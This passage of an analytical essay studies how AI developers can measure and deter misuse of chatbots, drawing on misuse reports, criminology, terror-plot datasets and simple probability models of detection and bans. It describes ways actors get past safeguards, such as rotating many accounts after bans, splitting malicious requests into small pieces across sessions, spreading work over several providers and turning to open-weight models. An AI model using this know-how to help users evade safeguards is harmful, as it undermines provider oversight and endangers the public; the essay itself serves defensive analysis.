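Harmful answers are much more common than attacks, and a provider could record what caused each answer. It could group the successful prompts by similar wording, as Shen and colleagues did, and count how many unrelated actors used prompts from each group. Nuclear analysts do something similar with the *alpha-factor model*, which uses the shares of failure events that involve exactly one part, two parts, three parts and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)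 names it as one of the two predominant models. If 95% of successful jailbreaks had one user each and 5% had hundreds, most jailbreaks would look isolated even though most harmful answers came from the shared 5%.

Dates would help distinguish copying from other shared causes. If near-identical prompts spread from account to account over several weeks, people are probably passing them on. If many differently worded requests start to work on the same day, the cause is more likely a faulty update or a new model. Providers would also need to record when they learned of each jailbreak, when they fixed it, and how many of its users found another way in. They would have to share these records, because a user who switched to another company after a fix would otherwise look like someone the fix had stopped.

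Misuse is hardest to count when a filter misses a jailbreak completely, because it then misses everyone who uses that jailbreak. Piet and colleagues tested a partial remedy. They separated the suspected jailbreak from the user's question, attached it to other questions already known to be harmful, and checked whether a model answered them. This method missed more jailbreaks overall than the filter they retrained every week, but it caught some new kinds that the filter missed.

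## What records of misuse show about who does it

People who think the danger comes from a few determined actors are claiming that misuse is unevenly spread among users. No AI developer has published a measurement of how uneven it is. Researchers have measured this for juvenile crime and false news, and in both cases a small group was responsible for most of it.

### Juvenile crime and false news

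In *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), the criminologists Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin studied 9,945 boys born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from at least their tenth birthday to their eighteenth. They used school, police and military draft records to find the boys and count their offences. In *Prevalence of Delinquency* (1990), Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio compared the results with those for 13,160 boys born in 1958.

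| Recorded offences before age 18 | Boys born in 1945 | Boys born in 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| One | 16.2% | 13.7% |
| Two to four | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Five or more | 6.3% | 7.5% |

In the older group, 627 boys had five or more offences. They were 18% of the boys with any record (Piper, 1985) and committed over half of all the offences (encyclopedia entry *Criminal Careers*).

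Luck explains very little of the concentration of offences. The group had just over 10,000 offences, about one per boy. If these had been spread among the boys at random, 37% would have had none and about 36 boys would have had five or more.

This knowledge is harder to use in advance. By definition, nobody could be sure that a boy belonged to the top group until his fifth offence. The 627 averaged a little over eight offences each, so stopping them all right after the fifth would have prevented only about 20% of the total. Piper quotes an earlier researcher, Petersilia, who argued that locking up frequent offenders reduces crime only if such a group exists and the authorities can identify its members.

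The sharing of false news was even more concentrated. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019), Nir Grinberg and colleagues matched Twitter accounts to US voter registration records to identify 16,442 accounts belonging to real people. About 16 of those people, or 0.1%, shared nearly 80% of the group's links to websites known for publishing fabricated news. With so few people, that figure could easily have been somewhat different in another sample, but the sharing would still have been extremely uneven.

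It is reasonable to expect AI misuse to be uneven too, but the exact shares from these studies don't apply to it. Both groups of researchers chose whom to study without regard to what those people had done, so they could also count those who had done nothing. Tweets were public, so Grinberg and colleagues didn't have to rely on anyone catching the sharers. An AI developer, by contrast, knows about misuse only if its systems or staff detect it.

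Both studies also count acts. This suits harms that add up, but it gives a boy with ten thefts ten times the weight of a boy with one murder. The people who misuse AI most often may commit most of the fraud, and the person who causes a single catastrophe may still not be among them.

### One actor with 29 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh produced at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 fabricated stories in support of a political party. The person used a program to request them from Claude in fixed batches, and rotated through 29 accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection.

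A French advertising agency used Claude through one account to write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news websites. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on the articles.

The most persistent actor ran a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a grant application from the platform for research that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The platform also used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

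Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". They show that one determined actor can account for a great deal of activity, but not that most misuse comes from such actors. Producing a lot of content also doesn't necessarily cause much harm. Most of the French agency's articles that Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers, and it found no evidence that the Bangladeshi stories had spread beyond the accounts that posted them.

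### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also published an analysis of many more cases, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In a longer account, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain that automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts. The three then selected those with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

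All 832 sought help with cyberattacks, because that was the condition for inclusion. The analysis therefore doesn't show what share of banned users wanted such help, let alone what share of all users. Within the group, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for *lateral movement*, which means working deeper into a network after breaking in.

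Those 54 accounts were the most worrying. Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The 54 averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Technical skill was a poor predictor of a high score. The least skilled actors used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Guru and colleagues say the highest-risk actors often look ordinary in the number and type of techniques they use. A developer that searches for unusual activity may therefore miss its most dangerous users.

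The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. But actors probably also became more dangerous, since more of them asked for help with operating inside networks they had already entered.

The requirement for detail probably also overrepresents persistent users, because an account that the company banned after its first malicious request would have left little to match against the catalogue. Both versions of the analysis use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so if the person with 29 accounts had been a hacker, they could have appeared in the figures 29 times.

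### Warning signs before two shootings

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mother Jones (2026), staff debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm and banned the account instead. About eight months later the 18-year-old user killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CP24 (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI had confirmed that staff considered a referral and decided against it.

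The attacker had a second account. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it only after police named her. Until then, OpenAI's records would have shown a banned user who had left and an unrelated customer.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the warning was. OpenAI refused to give the chat history to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), although it has also lost a bid to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). Thirty people who were at the shooting have sued, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) summarises their claims, which no court has yet tested. A warning sign also doesn't show that the chatbot gave meaningful assistance, because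 a user may reveal a violent intention without getting any help.

In the other case, prosecutors accuse a man of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Futurism reports that his questions to ChatGPT included how the country would react to a shooting, how to turn off the safety catch on his gun and what ammunition to use. A politics student might ask the first question, and any new gun owner might ask the other two.

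A hypothetical calculation shows how much it can matter to see such questions together. Suppose one user in ten million is planning a shooting, and each of the three questions is 50 times as common among them as among other users. If the questions are otherwise unrelated, asking one multiplies the odds that a user is planning a shooting by 50, and asking all three multiplies them by 125,000.

| What the developer sees in one account | Chance that the user is planning a shooting |
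|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 1 in 10 million |
| One of the questions | about 1 in 200,000 |
| Two of the questions | about 1 in 4,000 |
| All three questions | about 1 in 80 |

If someone asks one question from one account and two from another, the estimated chance that they are dangerous never rises above 1 in 4,000 on either account. Even with all three questions seen together, about 79 of every 80 people flagged would be harmless. The true share would be higher, because someone who has just bought a gun is likely to ask both of the practical questions.

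In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published after the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI acknowledges that a message can look harmless on its own but belong to a worrying pattern across conversations. It says that trained reviewers assess flagged accounts in context, and that when it bans a user, it tries to ban their other accounts too. These aims are sensible, but the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case shows how hard it is to ban all of a user's accounts.

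People who deliberately hide their purpose are even harder to find. Anthropic describes a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to obtain goods with military uses despite European export controls. He asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each request looked mundane. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker, but Anthropic says its safeguards worked less well when the hacker split the work into small pieces over later sessions. A safety test that grades one request at a time would count many of those pieces as ordinary use.

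### Why the records give no rate

Records of bans don't show what share of a model's users seriously misuse it, because they give neither the number of people who do so nor the number of people who use the model.

Records of misuse include only people who were caught, so they can overstate or understate the share of misusers who are persistent. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model in a year. Nine hundred try once each, and the other 100 try 100 times each. If every try has a 1% chance of detection, the developer will catch about nine of the 900 and 63 of the 100. Persistent people will then make up 88% of its records, although they are only 10% of those who misuse the model. But if the persistent people are careful enough to cut their chance of detection to one in 100,000 per try, the developer will probably catch none of them, and misuse will appear to consist of isolated lapses.

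Criminologists have the same problem with police records. Moffitt (1993) points out that antisocial behaviour begins long before it first appears in them. Researchers who dated its start from a first arrest or conviction therefore placed it years too late, in mid-adolescence.

Accounts are also a poor substitute for people, as several of Anthropic's cases show.

| Case | What the developer sees | Who is behind it |
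|---|---|---|
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 accounts | One person |
| A reseller whose customers included a virus researcher | One account | More than a dozen unrelated customers |
| Attacks on European political parties and media | Traffic on keys stolen from paying customers | One French-speaking hacker |
| Mass surveillance software for Mali | One subscriber | A state intelligence service |

Counting accounts would overstate the number of actors in the first case and understate it in the second. In the third, the malicious traffic appeared under the names of the hacker's victims. The hacker ran the campaign this way for a month and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

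Developers also have no record of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, and people who expect to be banned have the most reason to use them. In the Malian case, a consultant used Claude to help build the software, but the finished system runs on AI models installed on local computers. Anthropic banned the account and says that this did not affect the system already in use.

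Another reason the shootings can't be used to calculate a rate is that journalists started with attackers and then checked whether they had used a chatbot. Even if journalists did this for every attack, they would learn how many attackers had used one, but not how many users with similar conversations go on to attack. To learn that, someone would have to follow everyone OpenAI flagged for violent content in June 2025, including those who never attacked anyone.

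Anthropic's section on biology comes closest to a systematic count, because it covers a defined group over a defined period. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But it chose this group because it already had suspicions about it, so the result doesn't show how other users behave.

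### Estimating the number nobody caught

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake without counting them all. They net some, mark them, put them back and net again later. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and developers could apply it to their lists of banned actors. If developer A has a list of n_A actors, developer B has a list of n_B, and m actors appear on both, then

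total number of actors ≈ n_A × n_B ÷ m

Suppose developer A has caught 400 people seeking help with ransomware, developer B has caught 300, and 60 are on both lists. A has caught 60 of B's 300, or 20%. If A has caught the same share of all the people seeking such help, the total is 400 ÷ 0.2, or 2,000. Together the two developers have caught 640, so about 1,360 remain undetected. With chance as the only source of error, the 95% range for the total is roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

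The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. In practice careless people will tend to get caught everywhere and careful people nowhere. Write p_A and p_B for a person's chances of being caught by each developer. The expected overlap is the total number of actors times the average of p_A × p_B, so on average the formula gives about

true total × (average p_A × average p_B) ÷ average of (p_A × p_B)

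When actors who are more likely to be caught by one developer are also more likely to be caught by the other, the two lists overlap more than the formula assumes, and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 500 careless actors, each with a 50% chance of being caught by each developer, and 1,500 careful ones with a 2% chance. Each list would have about 280 names, with about 126 on both. The formula would give roughly 620 actors, less than a third of the true 2,000.

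An estimate that is too low still gives a lower bound on the number of people missed. It would have shown at least that the developers were missing a substantial group. No similar calculation gives an upper bound, because there could always be more people whom neither developer has any real chance of catching.

Other errors push the estimate upwards, so it might no longer be a lower bound. If the developers failed to recognise half of the 60 shared actors because those actors used different names, the first example would give 4,000 instead of 2,000. People who use only one company's models would also make the overlap too small. To recognise shared actors, the developers would have to match payment details, phone numbers, devices and reused code without exposing innocent customers. They would also have to finalise their lists before sharing tips, because if A tells B whom to look for, the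 overlap grows and the estimate falls.

Some actors certainly misuse more than one company's models. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used several companies' models to run more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Anthropic says it shares findings with other developers, but it has not published a list that matches actors across companies, and an actor who uses only open-weight models would not appear on any company's list.

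### How large the dangerous group could be

The evidence supports the claim that misuse is unevenly spread across users. Single actors have produced thousands of articles or attacked dozens of organisations, which almost no ordinary user does. This pattern is unsurprising given studies of crime and false news. But the evidence doesn't support any particular figure for the number of dangerous users, and these records couldn't distinguish Bostrom's one person in a million from one in a hundred million.

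A developer could learn more by examining randomly chosen users, whether or not its filters had flagged them. But if it examined 100,000 users and found no serious misuse attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 by the rule of three, or 36,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. It would do better to examine a large share of the users its filters rate as suspicious and a small random share of the rest, then weight the results to account for the different sampling rates. Even this would miss people whose requests look ordinary to both the filters and the reviewers.

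Police could supply a more independent second list. Suppose they arrest 200 people for ransomware in a year and find from their devices that 120 had used commercial AI models for the crime, 40 had used only open-weight models and 40 had used none. If developers had already caught 30 of the 120, that would suggest they catch about a quarter of such users. If the developers' combined list had 500 ransomware actors, the total would then be about 2,000, plus roughly 670 who used only open-weight models. Investigators would have to leave out arrests that began with a developer's tip, and the totals would probably still be too low because police and developers both tend to catch careless people. This method could work for ransomware if there were enough arrests, but mass shootings are too rare, and there have been no arrests for AI-assisted epidemics.

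## Whether an attacker needs to succeed only once

We may never know how many dangerous users a model has. A well-known argument implies that even a few are too many, because defenders must succeed every time and an attacker only once. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* reports that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) told the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." The IRA had bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton on 12 October 1984, while she was staying there with much of her cabinet. The bomb killed five people but left Thatcher unhurt.

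Computer security specialists call the same idea the *defender's dilemma*. Michael Howard and David LeBlanc's handbook for programmers, *Writing Secure Code* (2002), divides it into four principles. The defender must protect every point, while the attacker can choose the weakest. The defender can prepare only for known attacks, which leaves the attacker free to look for new ones. Because the attacker can strike at any time, the defender must always be on guard. The defender also has to obey rules that the attacker can ignore.

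The argument is strongest when a single success does all the damage, as with a pathogen that spreads around the world. Suppose that 200 groups each try to release one, and that the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To bring it below 5%, the authorities would have to stop more than 99.97% of attempts. Stopping earlier attempts would not reduce the harm from one that succeeded, because a pathogen can't be recalled after its release.

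### The intruder's dilemma

This argument assumes that each attempt is a fresh chance with no consequences for the attacker, but an attempt can also get the attacker caught. The IRA never succeeded in killing Thatcher, and police identified Patrick Magee as the Brighton bomber. He had checked in at the hotel under a false name almost four weeks before the explosion, and police later found his palm print on the registration card. In June 1985 they followed another IRA member to a meeting with him, then arrested Magee and four others in a Glasgow flat. The group had been preparing to set off sixteen bombs, mostly in seaside resorts.

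An intruder in a company's network leaves many signs, and the defender needs to notice only one of them to start responding. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich calls this the intruder's dilemma in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009). Somebody is more likely to notice the intruder as it spreads to more computers, but Bejtlich adds that this depends on how much of the network the defenders can see, which the security team often doesn't control. In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), he argues that intruders generally can't hide perfectly, continuously and for ever.

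In *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, Zeltser goes further and calls the defender's dilemma incorrect and counterproductive. That is too strong, because whether the dilemma is correct depends on how the attacker's chances combine.

### Parallel chances and chains

If an attacker has N independent chances and any one of them is enough, the chance of success is the familiar

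1 − (1 − p)^N

which rises towards 100% as N grows. If the attacker instead has to get through k steps unnoticed, the chances multiply:

q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k

where each q is the chance of passing that step, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. This product falls towards zero as k grows. With a 95% chance of passing each step, an attacker gets through 30 steps 21% of the time and through 60 steps only 5% of the time.

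Both formulas can apply at once, because several attackers may each have to complete a chain. If ten independent groups face 30 such steps, the chance that at least one group completes them all is 91%. With 60 steps, it is 38%. Adding steps, or making each one riskier for attackers, can protect the public even when a single success would be a disaster, though this protection shrinks as the number of groups grows.

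### The chance of being stopped

An attacker who keeps asking a chatbot for help is somewhere between these two cases. Each try is a new chance, but it is also a new risk of discovery. Suppose each try succeeds with chance s, gets the actor stopped for good with chance d, and otherwise changes nothing. Write P for the chance of ever succeeding. The first try succeeds with chance s. With chance 1 − s − d it settles nothing, and the actor is back at the start with the same chance P. So P = s + (1 − s − d)P, which gives

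P = s ÷ (s + d)

If each try has a chance s of succeeding and a chance d of getting the actor stopped first, the chance of eventual success with unlimited tries is P = s / (s + d). When s is 0.1% and d is 1%, P is about 9%. If the actor is limited to N tries, the chance is P × [1 − (1 − s − d)^N].

| Tries | Chance of success if nobody stops the actor | Chance of success if each try has a 1% chance of ending the effort |
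|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.1% |

An attacker succeeds or is detected after 91 tries on average. Detection makes little difference to an attacker who gives up after ten tries, but it removes almost all of the benefit a very patient one would get from continuing to try.

The formula assumes that s and d are the same for everyone, but differences in d matter a great deal. Suppose half of the actors have a 2% chance of getting caught on each try, while the other half are careful enough never to be caught. The average chance is still 1%. But if the careful half never give up, all of them eventually succeed, and the overall share who succeed rises from 9% to 52%. A developer that measured d on the people it had caught would badly overestimate its protection against the rest.

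### Coming back after a ban

A ban often doesn't stop an actor for good. If an actor can use ten accounts, and each gives an independent 1-in-11 (9%) chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (10/11)^10, or about 61%.

More generally, let r be the chance that a banned actor comes back. Only a share 1 − r of bans then ends the effort, so

P = s ÷ [s + d(1 − r)]

| Chance of returning after a ban (r) | Chance of ever succeeding, with s at 0.1% and d at 1% |
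|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 91% |

The formula depends on d and r only through the product d(1 − r), so doubling the share of bans that last has the same effect as doubling the rate of detection. If 99% of banned actors return, a developer could lower P from 91% to 50% by raising d tenfold, from 1% to 10%. It could get the same result by keeping out one banned actor in ten instead of one in a hundred, which may well be easier. This is the main case for identity checks, which can be imperfect but must make a new account harder to get than an email address.

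OpenAI says it takes steps to detect and stop new accounts after a ban, but it doesn't say how often this works. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly review of terrorism, describes how hard this can be. Extremists keep backup channels and aliases on decentralised services, and these reappear automatically when deleted. For them, r is close to 1, and it makes more sense to treat a ban as lost time, as Clymer and colleagues do, than as the end of the effort.

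Developers could also share the names of people they ban. Suppose five companies offer equally well-guarded models, and an actor gets one account at each. If each company acts alone, the actor has five chances and succeeds 38% of the time. If a ban at one company also closes the other four accounts, the figure falls back to 9%. But a mistaken ban would then shut an innocent person out of all five services. A company with ChatGPT's estimated traffic that wrongly banned someone after one in a million harmless queries would ban up to 4,400 people a day. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, and a shared list would need at least a similar appeals process.

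### The race between plotters and police

Terrorist plots provide a rough test of this, because researchers have counted both the attacks that happened and many that didn't. In *Terror Queues*, the operations researcher Edward Kaplan (2010) modelled the race between plotters and undercover agents with a continuous version of s ÷ (s + d), in which both are rates per year. In his example, plotters start 100 plots a year, and an undiscovered plot takes a year on average to carry out. Of the 30 agents, an average of 15 are busy with plots they have already found. The other 15 discover any given plot at a combined rate of 1.5 a year. The agents therefore stop 1.5 ÷ (1 + 1.5), or 60%, of the plots, and 40 attacks a year succeed.

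Because busy agents can't look for new plots, d falls as the number of plots rises. If the number of plots in this example doubled to 200 a year, about 22 agents would be busy, the share stopped would fall to 44%, and successful attacks would rise from 40 to 112. A tool that brought in more plotters would make every plotter harder to catch. A developer with a fixed number of human reviewers has the same problem.

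False leads occupy agents in the same way. In a set of slides also called *Terror Queues* (2026), Kaplan cites an audit of about 108,000 potential threats that the FBI documented between July 2004 and November 2007. The overwhelming majority had no link to terrorism.

*Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) uses court records and other public sources to study 35 real plots from September 2001 to June 2011. Police stopped 28 of them (80%) with arrests, and the other seven ended in an attempted or completed attack, so d in the formula was about four times s. IIASA's *Modeling terrorism* (2014) reports Kaplan's calculation that doubling the number of FBI agents would raise the detection rate from 80% to 89%. The formula gives the same result, since doubling d makes it eight times s, and 8 ÷ (8 + 1) is 89%. Each further doubling would roughly halve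 the remaining successes, but no number of agents would bring them to zero.

The average plot lasted 270 days, which gave police plenty of time. If AI let plotters work three times as fast while police found them at the same daily rate, s would triple and the share of plots that police stop would fall from 80% to 57%, so more than twice as many would succeed. Speed is a concern because GAO's investigators got attack plans from chatbots in hours instead of weeks or months. But planning is only part of a plot, and AI may do much less to shorten the rest.

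A constant ratio of s to d also requires the risk of discovery to rise and fall in proportion to the chance of an attack over the life of a plot. Kaplan (2015) states this assumption in *Socially efficient detection of terror plots*. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, plotters were easy to discover while buying weapons and almost impossible to discover afterwards.

### What 1,201 plots show

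A much larger dataset, PIRUS-Plots, covers extremists of all ideologies who radicalised in the United States. In *The Mobilization Puzzle*, Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023) used it to study 1,201 planned property crimes and violent plots from 1990 to 2021. They call a plot "foiled" if police disrupted it before anyone could use a weapon, and "failed" if the plotters made a mistake, changed their minds or had a weapon that didn't work. About 50% of plots were foiled, 8% failed, and 43% led to an attack. The attackers achieved their immediate goal in just over 30%.

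| Outcome | Property crimes | Plots with few intended casualties | Plots to kill or injure four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foiled | 14% | 41% | 64% |
| Failed | 9% | 7% | 8% |
| Attack carried out | 77% | 52% | 28% |
| Goal achieved | 76% | 46% | 9% |

The people who tried to do the most harm usually failed, which supports the intruder's dilemma. So does the finding that the average extremist takes part in only one plot. If failed attackers could simply try again, as the IRA's statement implies, far more of them should appear in the data several times.

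But the number of steps doesn't explain the differences in the table. Jensen and colleagues found that mass-casualty attackers often did little more than choose a target and get a gun, while attacks on infrastructure required surveillance, recruits and expertise. If the number of steps were decisive, the shootings would have succeeded more often than the sabotage. The likelier explanation is that people notice and report plans to kill more readily than plans to damage property, and that police work harder to stop them. Would-be mass killers often make threats beforehand, and tips from the community exposed nearly a third of the violent plots that police foiled.

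Recent European figures follow the same pattern. Of 45 terrorist attacks and plots that EU countries reported for 2025, 22 were completed, 20 foiled and three failed, according to Europol. Left-wing and anarchist attackers, who mainly targeted buildings and vehicles, completed 11 of 12. Jihadists completed nine of 24, and the authorities foiled the other 15. The totals vary considerably from year to year. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) counted 34 completed attacks and 19 foiled ones for 2024.

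Talking to other people is one of the riskiest steps for an attacker. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots from 1993 to 2017, of which only 15 succeeded completely. In 61 of the 114 cases where researchers could tell when the authorities discovered the plot, they discovered it at the earliest stage, when the plotters first communicated their intentions. Attackers who acted entirely alone were behind only 14% of plots, but about 63% of those plots had some success.

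AI could be dangerous largely regardless of how good its answers are, because a plotter who gets advice from a chatbot doesn't have to ask a person who may turn out to be an informer. The company that runs the chatbot may still notice. Europol reports that in September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives for an attack on a prominent public figure, and were detected because of their internet searches on how to do it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids both the risk of asking an informer and the risk of being noticed by a chatbot company.

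### How far to trust the plot data

Success rates based on known plots can be too low or too high. PIRUS-Plots includes only plots that led to an arrest, charge or conviction, so it leaves out unsolved attacks. Successful arsonists who were never caught may be especially common, so the true success rate of property crimes could be even higher than 77%. The dataset also leaves out plots that failed before anyone noticed them, which makes the success rate look higher than it is.

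Some foiled plots, however, might never have existed without the police. In many cases undercover agents supplied a fake bomb and waited for the suspect to try to set it off. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) notes that organisations which follow terrorism trials think the US government has exaggerated the number of plots it foiled. Informants and undercover agents helped to foil 316 of the plots in PIRUS-Plots. Even on the extreme assumption that none of these should count, the share of plots that led to an attack would rise from 43% to at most 58%, leaving more than four in ten that did not.

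Researchers also have to decide how vague a plan can be and still count. The University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* describes a rule that excludes a case if the perpetrator, the target and the preparations are all uncertain. It also warns that a case can look quite different once it comes to trial.

PIRUS-Plots excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the attackers radicalised abroad, and this is its most important omission for the IRA's argument. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in a morning, while all the violent attacks in the dataset killed 573 in 32 years. A defender can stop most plots and still suffer most of the possible damage if the worst plot succeeds.

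### One answer, a long project or a campaign

The defender's dilemma fits AI misuse best when a single answer completes the harm. A fake sexual image of a real person, for instance, does harm as soon as somebody has it, and banning the account afterwards doesn't delete it. Detection can only help by stopping people after failed attempts, before they succeed. If 100 people try to get such an image and each has a 9% chance, about nine will get it, and the chance that at least one does is over 99.9%. Finding a universal jailbreak is similar, because once one person finds it, everyone else can use it. Preventing these harms depends mainly on refusals and filters, which lower s.

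The chain is a better model for a project that takes many queries over several weeks. If an actor needs k answers and a single ban would end the project, the chance of finishing is (s ÷ (s + d))^k. Suppose the actor has a good jailbreak that works on half of all tries.

| Answers needed | Chance of finishing if d is 0.1% | Chance of finishing if d is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 20 | 96% | 67% |
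| 300 | 55% | 0.3% |

A monitoring system that catches only one try in a hundred is almost useless against someone who needs one answer, but it would stop nearly everyone who needs 300, even when the model's refusals have largely failed.

However, a ban doesn't erase the answers an actor already has. Somebody banned after the fiftieth answer can open a new account and ask for the fifty-first. At a d of 1%, getting 300 answers would lead to about six bans on average. An actor with ten accounts would finish about 91% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an actor with one. A ban may set a user back only an afternoon, far less than the foiled plot that sent Magee to prison and lost the IRA his whole team. Identity checks and referrals to the police therefore matter most for long projects. But somebody in the early weeks of a project may not pose the imminent risk that OpenAI requires before it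 tells the police.

An automated campaign, such as an AI agent trying to break into thousands of companies, can continue after a success. The useful measure is therefore the number of successes before somebody stops the campaign, which averages about s ÷ d if there are always more targets. If the agent has a 2% chance of getting into each company (s) and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of ending the campaign (d), the attackers can expect about 20 successes. Raising d to 1% would cut this to about two, but it would lower the chance of at least one success only from 95% to 67%.

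So the attacker in a campaign needs only one success to do *some* harm, and trying to prevent every success would be unrealistic. But Bejtlich's point that bigger intrusions are easier to notice still applies fully, provided that the first victim to notice something warns the others or the AI provider. A company that repairs its own systems without telling anyone does not raise d. Speed also matters, because an agent that attacks a thousand companies in an hour may be finished before anyone has read the first alert. The French-speaking hacker in Anthropic's report got into at least one target in three. To limit such an attacker to one break-in on average, defenders would need at least about a one-in-three chance of ending the campaign at each target.

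### Switching between models

All these figures for d assume that one company sees everything the actor does. If an actor spreads a project over several models, each company sees fewer tries and is less likely to recognise a pattern. For a long project, this might lower d for every try, as well as giving the actor spare accounts.

The least careful provider also matters more than the average. Suppose four of the five companies in the earlier example keep s at 0.1% and d at 1%, but the fifth has weaker safeguards, with s at 1% and d at 0.1%. An actor who tries all five then succeeds 94% of the time. If the four careful companies share their lists of banned users, the actor still succeeds 92% of the time, because the chance of success at the fifth company alone is 91%. Sharing lists does little unless the companies with the weakest safeguards take part, or have models too limited to give meaningful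 assistance.

With an open-weight model, d comes entirely from outside the model, through suspicious purchases, worried relatives, alert network defenders and accomplices who talk. A biological or bomb attack may still involve many steps and many chances of discovery. For someone making a fake image at home, d is practically zero, and the IRA's version of the argument holds almost exactly.

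## Which safety rates developers report and what they hide

Suppose a chatbot receives ten billion queries in a month, and 200,000 of them are requests for harmful help. A thousand actors each sent 200 of these requests. The safeguards block 99.5% of them, and the other 1,000 requests get a harmful answer. The developer could accurately describe the month in more than one way.

| What the developer counts | Result |
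|---|---|
| Harmful answers as a share of all queries | 1 in 10 million |
| Harmful answers as a share of harmful queries | 0.5% |
| Actors who got at least one, if tries are independent | 63% |
| Actors who got at least one, if 20 actors got them all | 2% |

The first two figures don't depend on how the 1,000 answers are distributed among the actors. If every try has the same independent chance of success, about 633 actors get an answer, and most of them get only one or two. But if a small group has a jailbreak that nobody else knows, 20 actors might get 50 answers each while the other 980 get none. A 0.5% failure rate could therefore mean that anywhere from five to all 1,000 actors succeeded.

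Which of these is worse depends on how many answers the harm requires. If one answer is enough, as with a fake sexual image, 633 successful actors are much worse than 20. If a project takes 50 answers, the 20 have what they need and almost none of the 633 do.

### Four ways to count

A developer can measure failures per query, per conversation, per account or per actor. Each rate is useful, but each can improve while the risk grows.

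| Rate | Divided by | Useful for | How it can fall while risk grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per query | All queries, or only harmful ones | Estimating the number of harmful answers, or comparing models on the same requests | Harmless or easily refused queries increase |
| Per conversation | Conversations with a harmful aim | Testing whether a user can steer a model gradually | Actors start new conversations more often |
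| Per account | Accounts that sought harmful help | Deciding whom to ban and checking that bans work | Actors open more accounts |
| Per actor | People or groups that sought harmful help | Serious harms, where it matters how many people get help | More actors try |

If ordinary traffic doubled to 20 billion queries and harmful answers rose by half to 1,500, the rate over all queries would fall from one in 10 million to one in 13 million. Dividing by harmful queries instead removes the effect of ordinary traffic, but extra refused requests can still lower the rate. If a news story led curious people to send 800,000 crude harmful requests that the model refused, the failure rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%, even though the original actors got the same answers as before.

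The rate per conversation depends on when people start a new one. Suppose people seek harmful help in 1,000 conversations and get it in 100. If they then learn to start a new conversation after every refusal, they might seek it in 5,000 conversations and get it in 200. The rate would fall from 10% to 4% even though the number of successes doubled.

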